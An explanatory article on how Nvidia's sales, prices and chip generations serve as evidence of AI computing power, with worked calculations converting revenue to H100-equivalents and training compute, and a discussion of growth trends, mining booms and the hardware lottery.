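# Nvidia's history as evidence for forecasts of AI computing power and AI progress

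## What Nvidia sells and why AI forecasters study it

Nvidia is an American company that designs computer chips. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but around 2010 to 2012 researchers began to train neural networks on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era to that change. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. It also makes nearly all of the AI chips (processors specialised for training or running AI models) that Nvidia's rivals design, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centre products brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue.

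People who forecast AI progress study Nvidia's sales, prices and product generations because they form the best public record of how much computing power AI developers have had. Forecasters use that record to estimate how large future training runs can be, and some also use it to estimate when AI will reach a given ability.

### Why neural networks suit a GPU

A neural network is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer processes an input by multiplying the input's numbers by the weights and adding up the products. In training, it does this for an enormous number of examples, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers.

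An example small enough to work out by hand has two artificial neurons, with weights (1, 2) and (3, 4), and two inputs, (5, 7) and (6, 8). Each neuron processes each input, which gives four results.

| | Input (5, 7) | Input (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron (1, 2) | 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 | 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| Neuron (3, 4) | 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 | 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 |

No result in the table depends on any other, so four people could each work out one at the same time and finish in a quarter of the time one person would need. A GPU likewise computes many results at once. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, contains 108 small processors. When it multiplies large matrices, software divides the grid of results into rectangular tiles and spreads them over those processors. An ordinary computer processor has fewer, more versatile cores, which suit work where each step has to wait for the one before.

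Matrices used in practice are much bigger. Multiplying two grids of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers produces about 67 million results and takes 1.1 trillion operations. An A100 running at its peak speed would finish in under four thousandths of a second.

### Counting computation

One addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the rule for counting them. If the first matrix has M rows and K columns, and the second has K rows and N columns, then there are M × N results, each result takes K multiplications and K additions, and the total is 2 × M × N × K. The example above comes to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 FLOP. (On paper it takes only 12, because a person does not bother to add the first product to zero. A chip does.)

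FLOP/s is a speed, the number of floating-point operations a chip can do each second. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both this speed and a total number of operations, which causes confusion. A quoted speed also means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. According to Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, the A100's peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format and half that in a more precise one.

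Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training one model. There are two ways to estimate it. Someone who knows the model can use a rule from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*: about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Processing the token takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. Someone who knows the hardware multiplies instead:

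training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a company runs 10,000 A100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At peak speed, they would do 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Assuming 40% utilisation, they would do 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model of 200 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". This run falls just short of that threshold at 40% utilisation but would cross it at 42%.

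Chips often fall short of their peak speed because they are waiting for data. Nvidia's V100, an older chip, can do about 139 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 2,730 operations per byte, so the speed of the arithmetic is the limit. When a network processes one input at a time, the figure drops to about one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units mostly sit idle. Training processes many inputs together, which is one reason it makes good use of a GPU. Chips also lose time when work doesn't divide evenly among their processors. In one of Nvidia's tests on the A100, a matrix multiplication produced exactly 108 tiles, one for each processor. Making the matrix half a percent wider created nine more tiles, which needed a second round, and the job took about twice as long.

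Utilisation seems to matter less for growth over time than for any single estimate. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into its sources, such as more chips and faster chips, it left out utilisation because of the small number of data points and the size of the trend.

To add up different chips, forecasters usually convert them to H100-equivalents. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates how many H100s a chip is equivalent to by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit is based on specifications rather than measured performance, it overstates the performance of chips with fast arithmetic but slow memory.

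### Why training compute, and why Nvidia

Forecasters care about training compute because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error, or "loss", falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. For a language model, loss measures how badly it guesses the next token. A common form is L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where C is the training compute, L∞ is the floor below which more compute can't reduce the loss, and α sets how fast the loss falls towards that floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.05, provided that developers also chose the model's size well and had enough data. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Their curve held over eight orders of magnitude, though they noted that it must eventually flatten. *From Approximation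 to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes the floor and treats the formula as a local empirical model, since different experiments produce different slopes.

If compute reduces error this regularly, a good history of computing power is useful to forecasters, and Nvidia's is the best available. One reason is that Nvidia supplied most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts its share at over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google, which has the next largest share, makes TPUs primarily for its own data centres and does not disclose how many it has.

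Nvidia also publishes quarterly accounts that list data centre revenue separately, so outsiders can track those sales. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is reportedly investigating the company's accounting, as Estrada (2026) describes in the Fortune article *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*. The precise focus is unclear, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing, but it is relevant to any forecast based on Nvidia's revenue.

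Nvidia also publishes the peak speed, memory and power draw of its data centre chips, so a forecaster can convert a number of chips into an amount of computing power without testing anything. The company was selling graphics chips in the 1990s, well before anyone trained a large neural network on one, so its history includes years when AI had no influence on its chips. Those early years could help a forecast or mislead it.

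### From sales to a date

A hardware-based forecast converts one quantity into another in a series of steps. The example below goes through each step. It starts with a statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and its close relatives) outside China for $100 billion. The later figures are illustrative.

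1. **Sales to chips.** The forecaster divides revenue by the average price. $100 billion at $25,000 a chip makes 4 million chips.
2. **Chips to total computing power.** Multiplying by speed gives about 4 million H100-equivalents. Adding other generations and other companies' chips gives the installed base, all the AI chips in service at a given time.
3. **Total computing power to the largest training run.** Suppose one developer uses 5% of those 4 million chips, or 200,000, on a single model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers, so the run comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a realistic size: Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.
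4. **Training compute to effective compute.** Better training methods reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview, Sevilla put the gain for language models at roughly a factor of 3 a year. After two years at that rate the run is worth nine times its raw FLOP by the standards of the starting year, or about 5.6 × 10²⁷.
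5. **Effective compute to an ability and a date.** The forecaster assumes that some ability appears at a certain level of effective compute, say a thousand times higher, and works out when growth will reach it. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. With algorithmic progress of 3 times a year on top, effective compute grows 15 times a year, and the wait is about two and a half years.

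The last step shows that such a date is more sensitive to the assumed growth rate than to the assumed compute requirement. If the ability needs ten times more effective compute than the forecaster assumed, the date moves only about ten months later, because at 15 times a year, effective compute grows tenfold in that time. According to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is half the rate for training compute. If training compute could grow no faster than that, the wait in the example would lengthen to about three years and five months. If it stopped growing and only the methods improved, the wait would be more than six years.

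Outsiders have had the least evidence about the step from total computing power to the largest training run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts more than 100,000 chips in the leading machines. But most of the world's AI chips do not belong to the best-known AI developers. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. Even those companies need many of their chips to serve users and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, for training and for running finished models. Before such estimates existed, forecasters had to reason from who owned the chips.

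Some forecasts cover only hardware. According to *Scaling Laws*, an online overview, Sevilla and colleagues projected that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and expected electricity and chip manufacturing to be the binding limits. A run of that size would be about 400 times as large as Grok 4's. The forecast gives no date for any AI ability, so a reader who wants one has to supply the last two steps.

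### Measuring the past and predicting ability

Whether Nvidia's record measures past computing power well is a separate question from whether it predicts what AI will be able to do, though the two are easy to confuse.

Epoch AI built a model that estimates chip numbers from Nvidia's revenue and checked the results against Huang's own totals. For the Hopper generation, the model gave 4.3 million chips, compared with his 4 million. For Blackwell, the next generation, it gave 2.54 million, about 15% below his 3 million. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's database span a factor of about two. When new capacity doubles every nine months, that uncertainty is equivalent to only about nine months of growth.

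A forecaster could count every chip correctly and still be badly wrong about when AI will reach a given level of ability. The forecast also depends on growth continuing at about the old rate, the largest training run keeping its share of total compute, methods continuing to improve, and the assumed relation between effective compute and ability holding for models bigger than any used to fit it. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, and among existing models compute is clearly linked to test scores. But Sastry and colleagues stress that compute alone does not determine capabilities, and that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less of it. Scaling laws predict loss, and knowing that a future model's loss will be 11% lower is not enough to determine whether the model can run a laboratory or a company.

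Nvidia has helped AI start-ups finance purchases of its own chips. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that this makes the underlying demand harder to assess. The financing hardly affects a count of past computing power, since a chip bought with a guaranteed loan calculates as fast as any other, but it matters a great deal for a projection. Some of those sales might not have happened without Nvidia's support, and in November 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company would be "disciplined and selective" about giving more.

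## Which part of the company's history to project from

A forecaster who extends a trend must first choose a starting year. This choice matters a great deal for Nvidia because the company's growth has changed pace several times. Its revenue grew by an average of 25% a year over the 20 years to January 2026, but by an average of 100% a year over the last three of those years.

The table below lists Nvidia's revenue by fiscal year. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025. The figures come from the company's annual reports and earnings releases, including those of 2010, 2013, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

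| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.38 | |
| 2007 | 3.07 | +29% |
| 2008 | 4.10 | +34% |
| 2009 | 3.42 | −16% |
| 2010 | 3.33 | −3% |
| 2011 | 3.54 | +7% |
| 2012 | 4.00 | +13% |
| 2013 | 4.28 | +7% |
| 2014 | 4.13 | −4% |
| 2015 | 4.68 | +13% |
| 2016 | 5.01 | +7% |
| 2017 | 6.91 | +38% |
| 2018 | 9.71 | +41% |
| 2019 | 11.72 | +21% |
| 2020 | 10.92 | −7% |
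| 2021 | 16.68 | +53% |
| 2022 | 26.91 | +61% |
| 2023 | 26.97 | 0% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | +126% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | +114% |
| 2026 | 215.9 | +65% |

To get the average annual growth over n years, a forecaster divides the last figure by the first, takes the n-th root and subtracts one. Nvidia's revenue grew by a factor of 50.4 in the 13 years from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2026. The 13th root of 50.4 is 1.35, so the average is 35% a year. The next table shows the same calculation for three starting years and extends each rate for another five years.

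| Starting year | Average growth to fiscal 2026 | Projected revenue in fiscal 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2006 | 25% a year | $0.67 trillion |
| Fiscal 2013 | 35% a year | $0.98 trillion |
| Fiscal 2023 | 100% a year | $6.9 trillion |

The highest projection is ten times the lowest. It is roughly a fifth of current US economic output, so the steepest growth rate probably can't last for five years. But that rate has been the best guide to later growth so far. Nvidia (2026) reported that revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier.

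A forecast based on a longer record can still miss a later change in growth. Someone who did this calculation in early 2013 would have found revenue growth of about 9% a year since fiscal 2006, or less than 1% a year since the peak of fiscal 2008. Those rates give revenue of $13 billion and $5 billion for fiscal 2026, when Nvidia's revenue was $216 billion. To choose a good starting year, a forecaster needs to know what caused each change in the growth rate and whether that cause still applies.

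### Games paid for parallel chips

Nvidia incorporated in California in April 1993 and became known for its graphics chips for personal computers. The colours of most pixels on a screen can be calculated independently, so graphics chips came to do many calculations at once. Neural networks suit the same design, but for decades they had too few users to fund specialised chips.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how several groups built special hardware for neural networks or other kinds of AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of the projects were short-lived because development was expensive and there was no consumer market. Thinking Machines, which made a highly parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial US military research funding ran out. According to Hooker, a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years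 to develop. Video games had enough buyers to cover such costs. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia similarly credits the scale of the gaming market for its move into scientific computing and AI.

At first, researchers who wanted to use graphics chips for other work had to write their calculations as drawing tasks. Nvidia removed this obstacle with CUDA, a programming system it announced in 2006 and released in 2007. CUDA lets programmers write fairly ordinary code and run it across all of a chip's small processors.

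*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) measured how much this helped with neural networks. It compared a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small processors, with a dual-core computer processor running highly optimised code. On a basic type of network the card was 12 to 72 times faster, and the gain was greatest for the largest networks. Updating a network of 45 million parameters on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. Training a four-layer network of 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. Comparable networks in published research at the time had 1.6 million to 3.8 million parameters.

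On Raina and colleagues' equipment, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5% was arithmetic. Moving data in and out of the card's memory took the rest. They got their speed-up by keeping the network's parameters on the card throughout training and copying the examples over in large batches. When a network needed many operations on small matrices, the card was only about ten times faster.

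None of this was visible in Nvidia's accounts. Revenue fell in fiscal 2009 and fiscal 2010, and the company made a net loss in both years.

### AlexNet and the break around 2010

The result that convinced most AI researchers came in 2012. A team at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled images for five to six days, using two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. The right label was missing from the five best guesses of the team's winning entry for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

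Epoch AI estimates AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is plausible under the hardware formula from the previous section. Each of the two cards had a peak speed of about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s, so together they could have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in five and a half days. The estimate therefore implies a utilisation of about 31%.

The faster growth in training compute probably began a little before AlexNet. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) dates the change to about 2010, using estimates for 123 notable systems published between 1952 and 2022. Researchers had been training neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006, some earlier networks were as large as AlexNet, and many speech recognition specialists had turned to deep networks before AlexNet. The exact year makes little difference here, because the doubling time is 5.6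 months with a start in 2010 and 5.7 months with a start in 2012, the year of AlexNet.

Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before the break and about every six months afterwards. The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over ten years, training compute grows by a factor of 64 at the earlier rate and about a million at the later one. The earlier rate is less certain because it rests on only 19 systems spread over almost six decades.

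Chips improved much more slowly than training compute grew. A chip that doubles in speed every two years gets about 1.4 times faster each year, while training compute was growing about fourfold, which leaves a factor of 2.8 a year to explain. The move to GPUs explains part of it. A 70-fold speed-up, near the top of the range that Raina and colleagues measured, equals about ten years of growth at the old rate, but researchers could make that switch only once.

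Most of the rest came from higher spending, as developers bought more chips and ran them for longer. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system for playing the board game Go. This growth depends on someone being willing to pay several times more every couple of years, so a forecaster can't extend it as one might extend a trend in chip engineering.

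Even after 2010, the estimated growth rate depends on the choice of years and systems. In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 systems and found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Alex Lyzhov (2021) pointed out that the largest training run of 2020 used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017, and argued that growth had stalled. The last column of this table extends each result for five years.

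| Analysis | Period | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 200,000 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | about 1,500 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 67 times |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | less than 6 times |

Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a jump in late 2015, when large companies began to train systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the trend predicted. A fitted line is too steep if it starts before the jump and ends soon after it, and too shallow if it starts at the top of the jump. When they cut their data off at the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 2018 result. They had data on fewer than 20 of the largest systems, and weren't confident that these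 formed a separate group.

Later data best matched the second row. Epoch AI found that training compute had kept growing by 4 to 5 times a year up to May 2024, doubling every five to six months. The longest window after the 2010 break had given the best forecast, probably because one unusual jump affects the slope less over a longer period. The choice of starting year matters much less when no break falls among the candidate years. Epoch AI got very similar results whether it started its breakdown of compute growth in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

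### Mining booms and the surge of 2023

Nvidia's revenue growth didn't change pace in 2010 or 2012. Researchers could train a record-breaking network on two gaming cards, so their purchases were tiny by the company's standards. In its annual report for the year of AlexNet, Nvidia (2013) named gaming, enterprise, mobile and cloud as its target markets. The report's examples of work that CUDA could speed up included molecular dynamics and financial modelling, but not neural networks. Revenue fell the following year. Fast growth began only in fiscal 2017, and some of it was unrelated to AI.

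Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by doing calculations that verify transactions, and GPUs did these calculations well for several currencies. As coin prices rose in 2017, miners bought large numbers of gaming cards. HotHardware reports that in the second quarter of fiscal 2018, Nvidia's gaming revenue was 52% higher than a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was 25% higher. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2022) found that mining had been a significant part of this growth and that Nvidia had failed to tell investors. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

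The boom ended in 2018. In the quarter to January 2019, Nvidia's revenue was 24% lower than a year earlier, and in fiscal 2020 it fell by 7%. A second boom ended in 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency that people mined on GPUs, stopped using miners. In the quarter to January 2023, Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 46% and its total revenue by 21%. Mining explains only part of that fall, since demand for personal computers was also dropping after the pandemic. The annual table shows no change for fiscal 2023 because a strong start to the year made up for the weak end.

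These episodes are a problem for anyone who uses early Nvidia revenue to measure AI computing. Cards bought to play games, mine cryptocurrency or train neural networks all went into the same line of the accounts. A forecaster in late 2017 who saw gaming revenue up by half and attributed the rise to AI would have been projecting from growth driven by cryptocurrency prices.

The 2023 surge had a different cause. In February 2023, Nvidia expected revenue of $6.50 billion for the next quarter. In May, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it forecast about $11 billion for the quarter after that. Revenue reached $22.1 billion in the quarter to January 2024, up 265% from a year earlier. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reports that data centre revenue rose 217% over the fiscal year, and that the computing part of it, which excludes networking equipment, rose 244%. Large cloud providers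 accounted for more than half of data centre revenue in the last quarter.

The company has since become mostly an AI business. TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) gives fiscal 2026 revenue of $193.7 billion for data centres, or 90% of the total, and $16.0 billion for gaming. Total revenue is now a fair guide to demand for AI chips, but it wasn't before 2023. A growth rate for total revenue that spans the change therefore mixes growth in gaming with growth in AI. In fiscal 2024, for example, the whole company grew by 126%, while its data centre business grew much faster. A forecaster who wants to include earlier years should use data centre revenue alone.

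### Hooker's hardware lottery

If a chip for video games made modern AI practical, the timing of AI progress depended on something outside AI research. Hooker generalises this as the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. But ordinary processors handled the arithmetic badly, because data had to pass between processor and memory through a single narrow channel. Most AI research at the time went into systems of hand-written logical rules, which ran well on the existing machines and programming languages. Deep networks became widely accepted only after researchers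 had tried them on gaming GPUs. Hooker contrasts a 2012 Google system that learned to recognise cats using 16,000 processor cores with one that did the same task a year later using two cores and four GPUs.

The argument implies that even someone who understood neural networks perfectly in 2000 could not have predicted when they would succeed, because the timing depended partly on the games market. The next important idea may also need hardware that doesn't exist yet, in which case Nvidia's sales would be of little use in predicting when that idea will succeed.

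The argument's strength is hard to judge because nobody can rerun the 1990s with different chips, and Hooker acknowledges that evidence about such counterfactuals is limited. Suitable hardware wasn't enough by itself. Sevilla and colleagues point out that researchers had described the value of GPUs for large machine learning models by 2005, seven years before AlexNet. AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled images, and the contest that supplied them began only in 2010. The history is better evidence that parallel chips were necessary for deep learning than that they decided its success.

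### Chips redesigned around neural networks

Researchers had almost no influence over the hardware they got in 2009, as the word "lottery" suggests, but they had much more once neural networks had commercial value. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units to its V100 chip. These circuits multiply small grids of numbers and add up the results in a single step. They gave the chip a peak of about 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers, around eight times what its ordinary circuits could do in 32-bit numbers. Nvidia built the units because customers were training neural networks, and they were of little use for graphics at the time.

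Hooker describes the same shift, with Google's TPU among her examples. New hardware makes economic sense only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so designers prefer tasks they expect to stay important, and matrix multiplication is a safe choice. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 paper on the history of language research, goes further, arguing that researchers can direct hardware design themselves. It recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which also helps create a market for the chips.

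But redesigning chips around one idea makes other ideas harder to try. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to fix some weaknesses of standard image-recognition networks. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If chips are built for Transformers, developers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion models, which might be better in the long run but lack efficient hardware.

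So the lottery argument and the reply to it are compatible. Gaming chips helped neural networks succeed, and that success then paid for chips that suited neural networks even better. This makes the current approach more likely to continue, which helps forecasters. If a very different approach replaced it, though, much of the computing power in today's data centres could be far less useful than its peak speed suggests.

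### Supply as cause and effect

Huang tends to describe advances in chips as leading to advances in AI. In early 2025 he claimed that computing costs had fallen so much over 20 years that "machine learning became logical", according to the games magazine PC Gamer. He didn't show how he calculated the fall, but cheaper computing did lead to progress in AI in the years up to AlexNet. In 2023 the influence ran the other way, as companies ordered far more chips after an AI product had impressed the public.

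Many forecasts project chip supply first and work out AI progress from it, as if AI progress did not affect supply. This is reasonable over a year or two. A new chip takes two to three years to design, so next year's chips depend mostly on decisions companies have already made. The assumption is much harder to defend over ten years, because by then supply will depend on how useful AI has turned out to be.

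Forecasts that treat chip supply and better methods as independent tend to have ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each will contribute a gain of either 10 or 100 times over some period, with equal chances. If the two are independent, the total gain has a 25% chance of being 100 times, a 50% chance of being 1,000 times and a 25% chance of being 10,000 times. But investors may spend more on chips when better methods make AI more useful, and less when the methods disappoint. If the two gains always move together, the middle case disappears and each extreme has a 50% chance. Reality is probably somewhere in between, so a forecaster who assumes independence will underestimate the chance of both very fast and very slow progress.

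The same feedback makes the historical correlation between chip sales and AI progress difficult to interpret. Both rose steeply after 2022, and some of the rise in sales was a response to the progress. Anyone who treats the whole correlation as the effect of chips on AI will overestimate how much an extra chip adds to progress. This is less of a problem for scaling laws, because researchers fit them to experiments in which they set the amount of compute themselves.

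The feedback also affects the choice of starting year. A trend that starts in 2023 includes the response of investors and cloud companies to three years of rapid AI progress. Extending it assumes that AI will keep impressing them about as much, which is part of what the forecast is meant to predict. A trend that starts in 2006 avoids most of that assumption only by averaging in a decade when hardly anyone bought chips for AI.

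## Estimating computing power from chip sales

In the opening example, Huang gave both the revenue from Hopper chips ($100 billion) and the number sold (4 million). Nvidia rarely discloses that much. In a normal quarter, outsiders learn the data centre business's revenue and have to estimate how many chips were sold and how fast those chips were. Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset has these estimates for each quarter since the start of 2022.

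### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's data centre revenue and subtracts sales of networking equipment, the cables and switches that connect chips. The remaining "compute" revenue was 82% of the total in fiscal 2024, 89% in fiscal 2025 and 84% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Epoch AI also subtracts the 1–5% of compute revenue that comes from software and cloud services.

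The next step is to split the rest among chip types, because a dollar buys far more computing power in some chips than in others. The H20, for example, is a much slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. Each counts as 0.15 of an H100, so together they equal about 150,000 H100s. Dividing the $12 billion by an H100 price of $28,000 would instead give about 430,000.

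Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown of its sales by chip, but its executives often give investors partial figures. For example, they reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025, and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. Epoch AI estimates the rest by judgement.

Epoch AI then divides each chip's revenue by an estimated price. The estimate for the GB200, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells mostly in racks of 72, shows how rough these prices are. Analysts estimated that a rack costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but that includes networking and parts that other companies supply. Huang had said that a Blackwell chip alone would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate a price of $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat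 unprincipled". It also calculated a lower price, $25,000 to $32,000, from the estimated production cost of about $6,400 and Nvidia's usual profit margin, but it trusts that method less.

Finally, it multiplies the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100. Only the first and last inputs come entirely from Nvidia.

| Input | What Nvidia discloses | What Epoch AI estimates |
|---|---|---|
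| Data centre revenue | A figure every quarter | Nothing |
| Networking | A separate figure in recent years | A 25% share for fiscal 2023 |
| Software and cloud services | Occasional figures | 1–5% of compute revenue |
| Split among chips | Remarks to investors | Most of the quarterly shares |
| Price per chip | An average of $25,000 for Hopper | A range for each chip, from press and analyst reports |
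| Speed per chip | Full specifications | Nothing |

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each quarter's sales evenly over its months and regroups them. This puts some sales slightly too early when sales are rising. Epoch AI also assigns probability distributions to uncertain inputs such as price and uses them to calculate a 90% range for the result. Its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is 541,000 B300 chips (the newer Blackwell model), with a range of 461,000 to 638,000. That is narrower than the twofold ranges typical of the dataset, because Nvidia discloses more than its rivals do. Adding up several quarters doesn't reduce the error much, because an assumed B300 price that is 10% too high makes the count too low in every quarter that includes B300s.

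The close match between Epoch AI's Hopper count and Huang's total is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers discovered in January 2026 that their code had been using higher prices than they intended. Correcting the mistake pushed their estimate above the number of Hopper chips Nvidia had apparently sold, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the total back to almost what it had been. Because they adjusted the model to fit Huang's figure, they can't also use that figure to test it. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the right figure for comparison is 3 million chips.

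### The last quarter of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that customers spent $32.0 billion on GB300 chips and $15.5 billion on GB200s in the fourth quarter of 2025. It also gives each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at $26,000: 2.33 times for the GB300 and 1.76 times for the GB200. A quick way to get H100-equivalents is to work out how many H100s the money would have bought and multiply by that ratio:

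- GB300: $32.0 billion ÷ $26,000 × 2.33 = 2.9 million
- GB200: $15.5 billion ÷ $26,000 × 1.76 = 1.05 million

The first answer is too high because H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, while these ratios are based on a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The two measures usually agree, because a chip can normally do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. The GB300 seems to be an exception. At a price of $43,000, a ratio of 2.33 makes each GB300 worth 3.9 H100s, but its 8-bit speed makes it worth 2.53. The higher figure apparently reflects its 4-bit speed, which Nvidia raised by more than the usual factor.

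Dividing by each chip's own price avoids the problem:

- GB300: $32.0 billion ÷ $43,000 = 745,000 chips, × 2.53 = 1.9 million
- GB200: $15.5 billion ÷ $37,000 = 419,000 chips, × 2.53 = 1.06 million

The total is about 2.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 3.9 million. The choice of number format changes the result by a third, which is more than the error Epoch AI gives for the price. Both totals are defensible, since a developer who can use 4-bit numbers does get the extra speed. But a forecaster who mixes the two measures will mistake a change of unit for growth.

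### The quarter to October 2026

Nvidia reported that revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was up 20% on the previous quarter and 103% on a year earlier. Data centre revenue rose faster, by 110% over the year, to $107.6 billion. The table below shows estimates from applying the same method to that figure, in millions of H100-equivalents, for three networking shares and three prices. The estimates assume that all the compute revenue came from GB300s, and they ignore software.

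| Networking share | $38,000 per chip | $43,000 per chip | $49,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

In the central case, $107.6 billion × 0.8 = $86.1 billion, which buys 2.0 million chips at $43,000 each, or 5.1 million H100-equivalents. Raising the price from its lowest value to its highest reduces the estimate by 22%, while raising the networking share from its smallest value to its largest reduces it by 12%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on the price, especially since Nvidia usually discloses the networking share.

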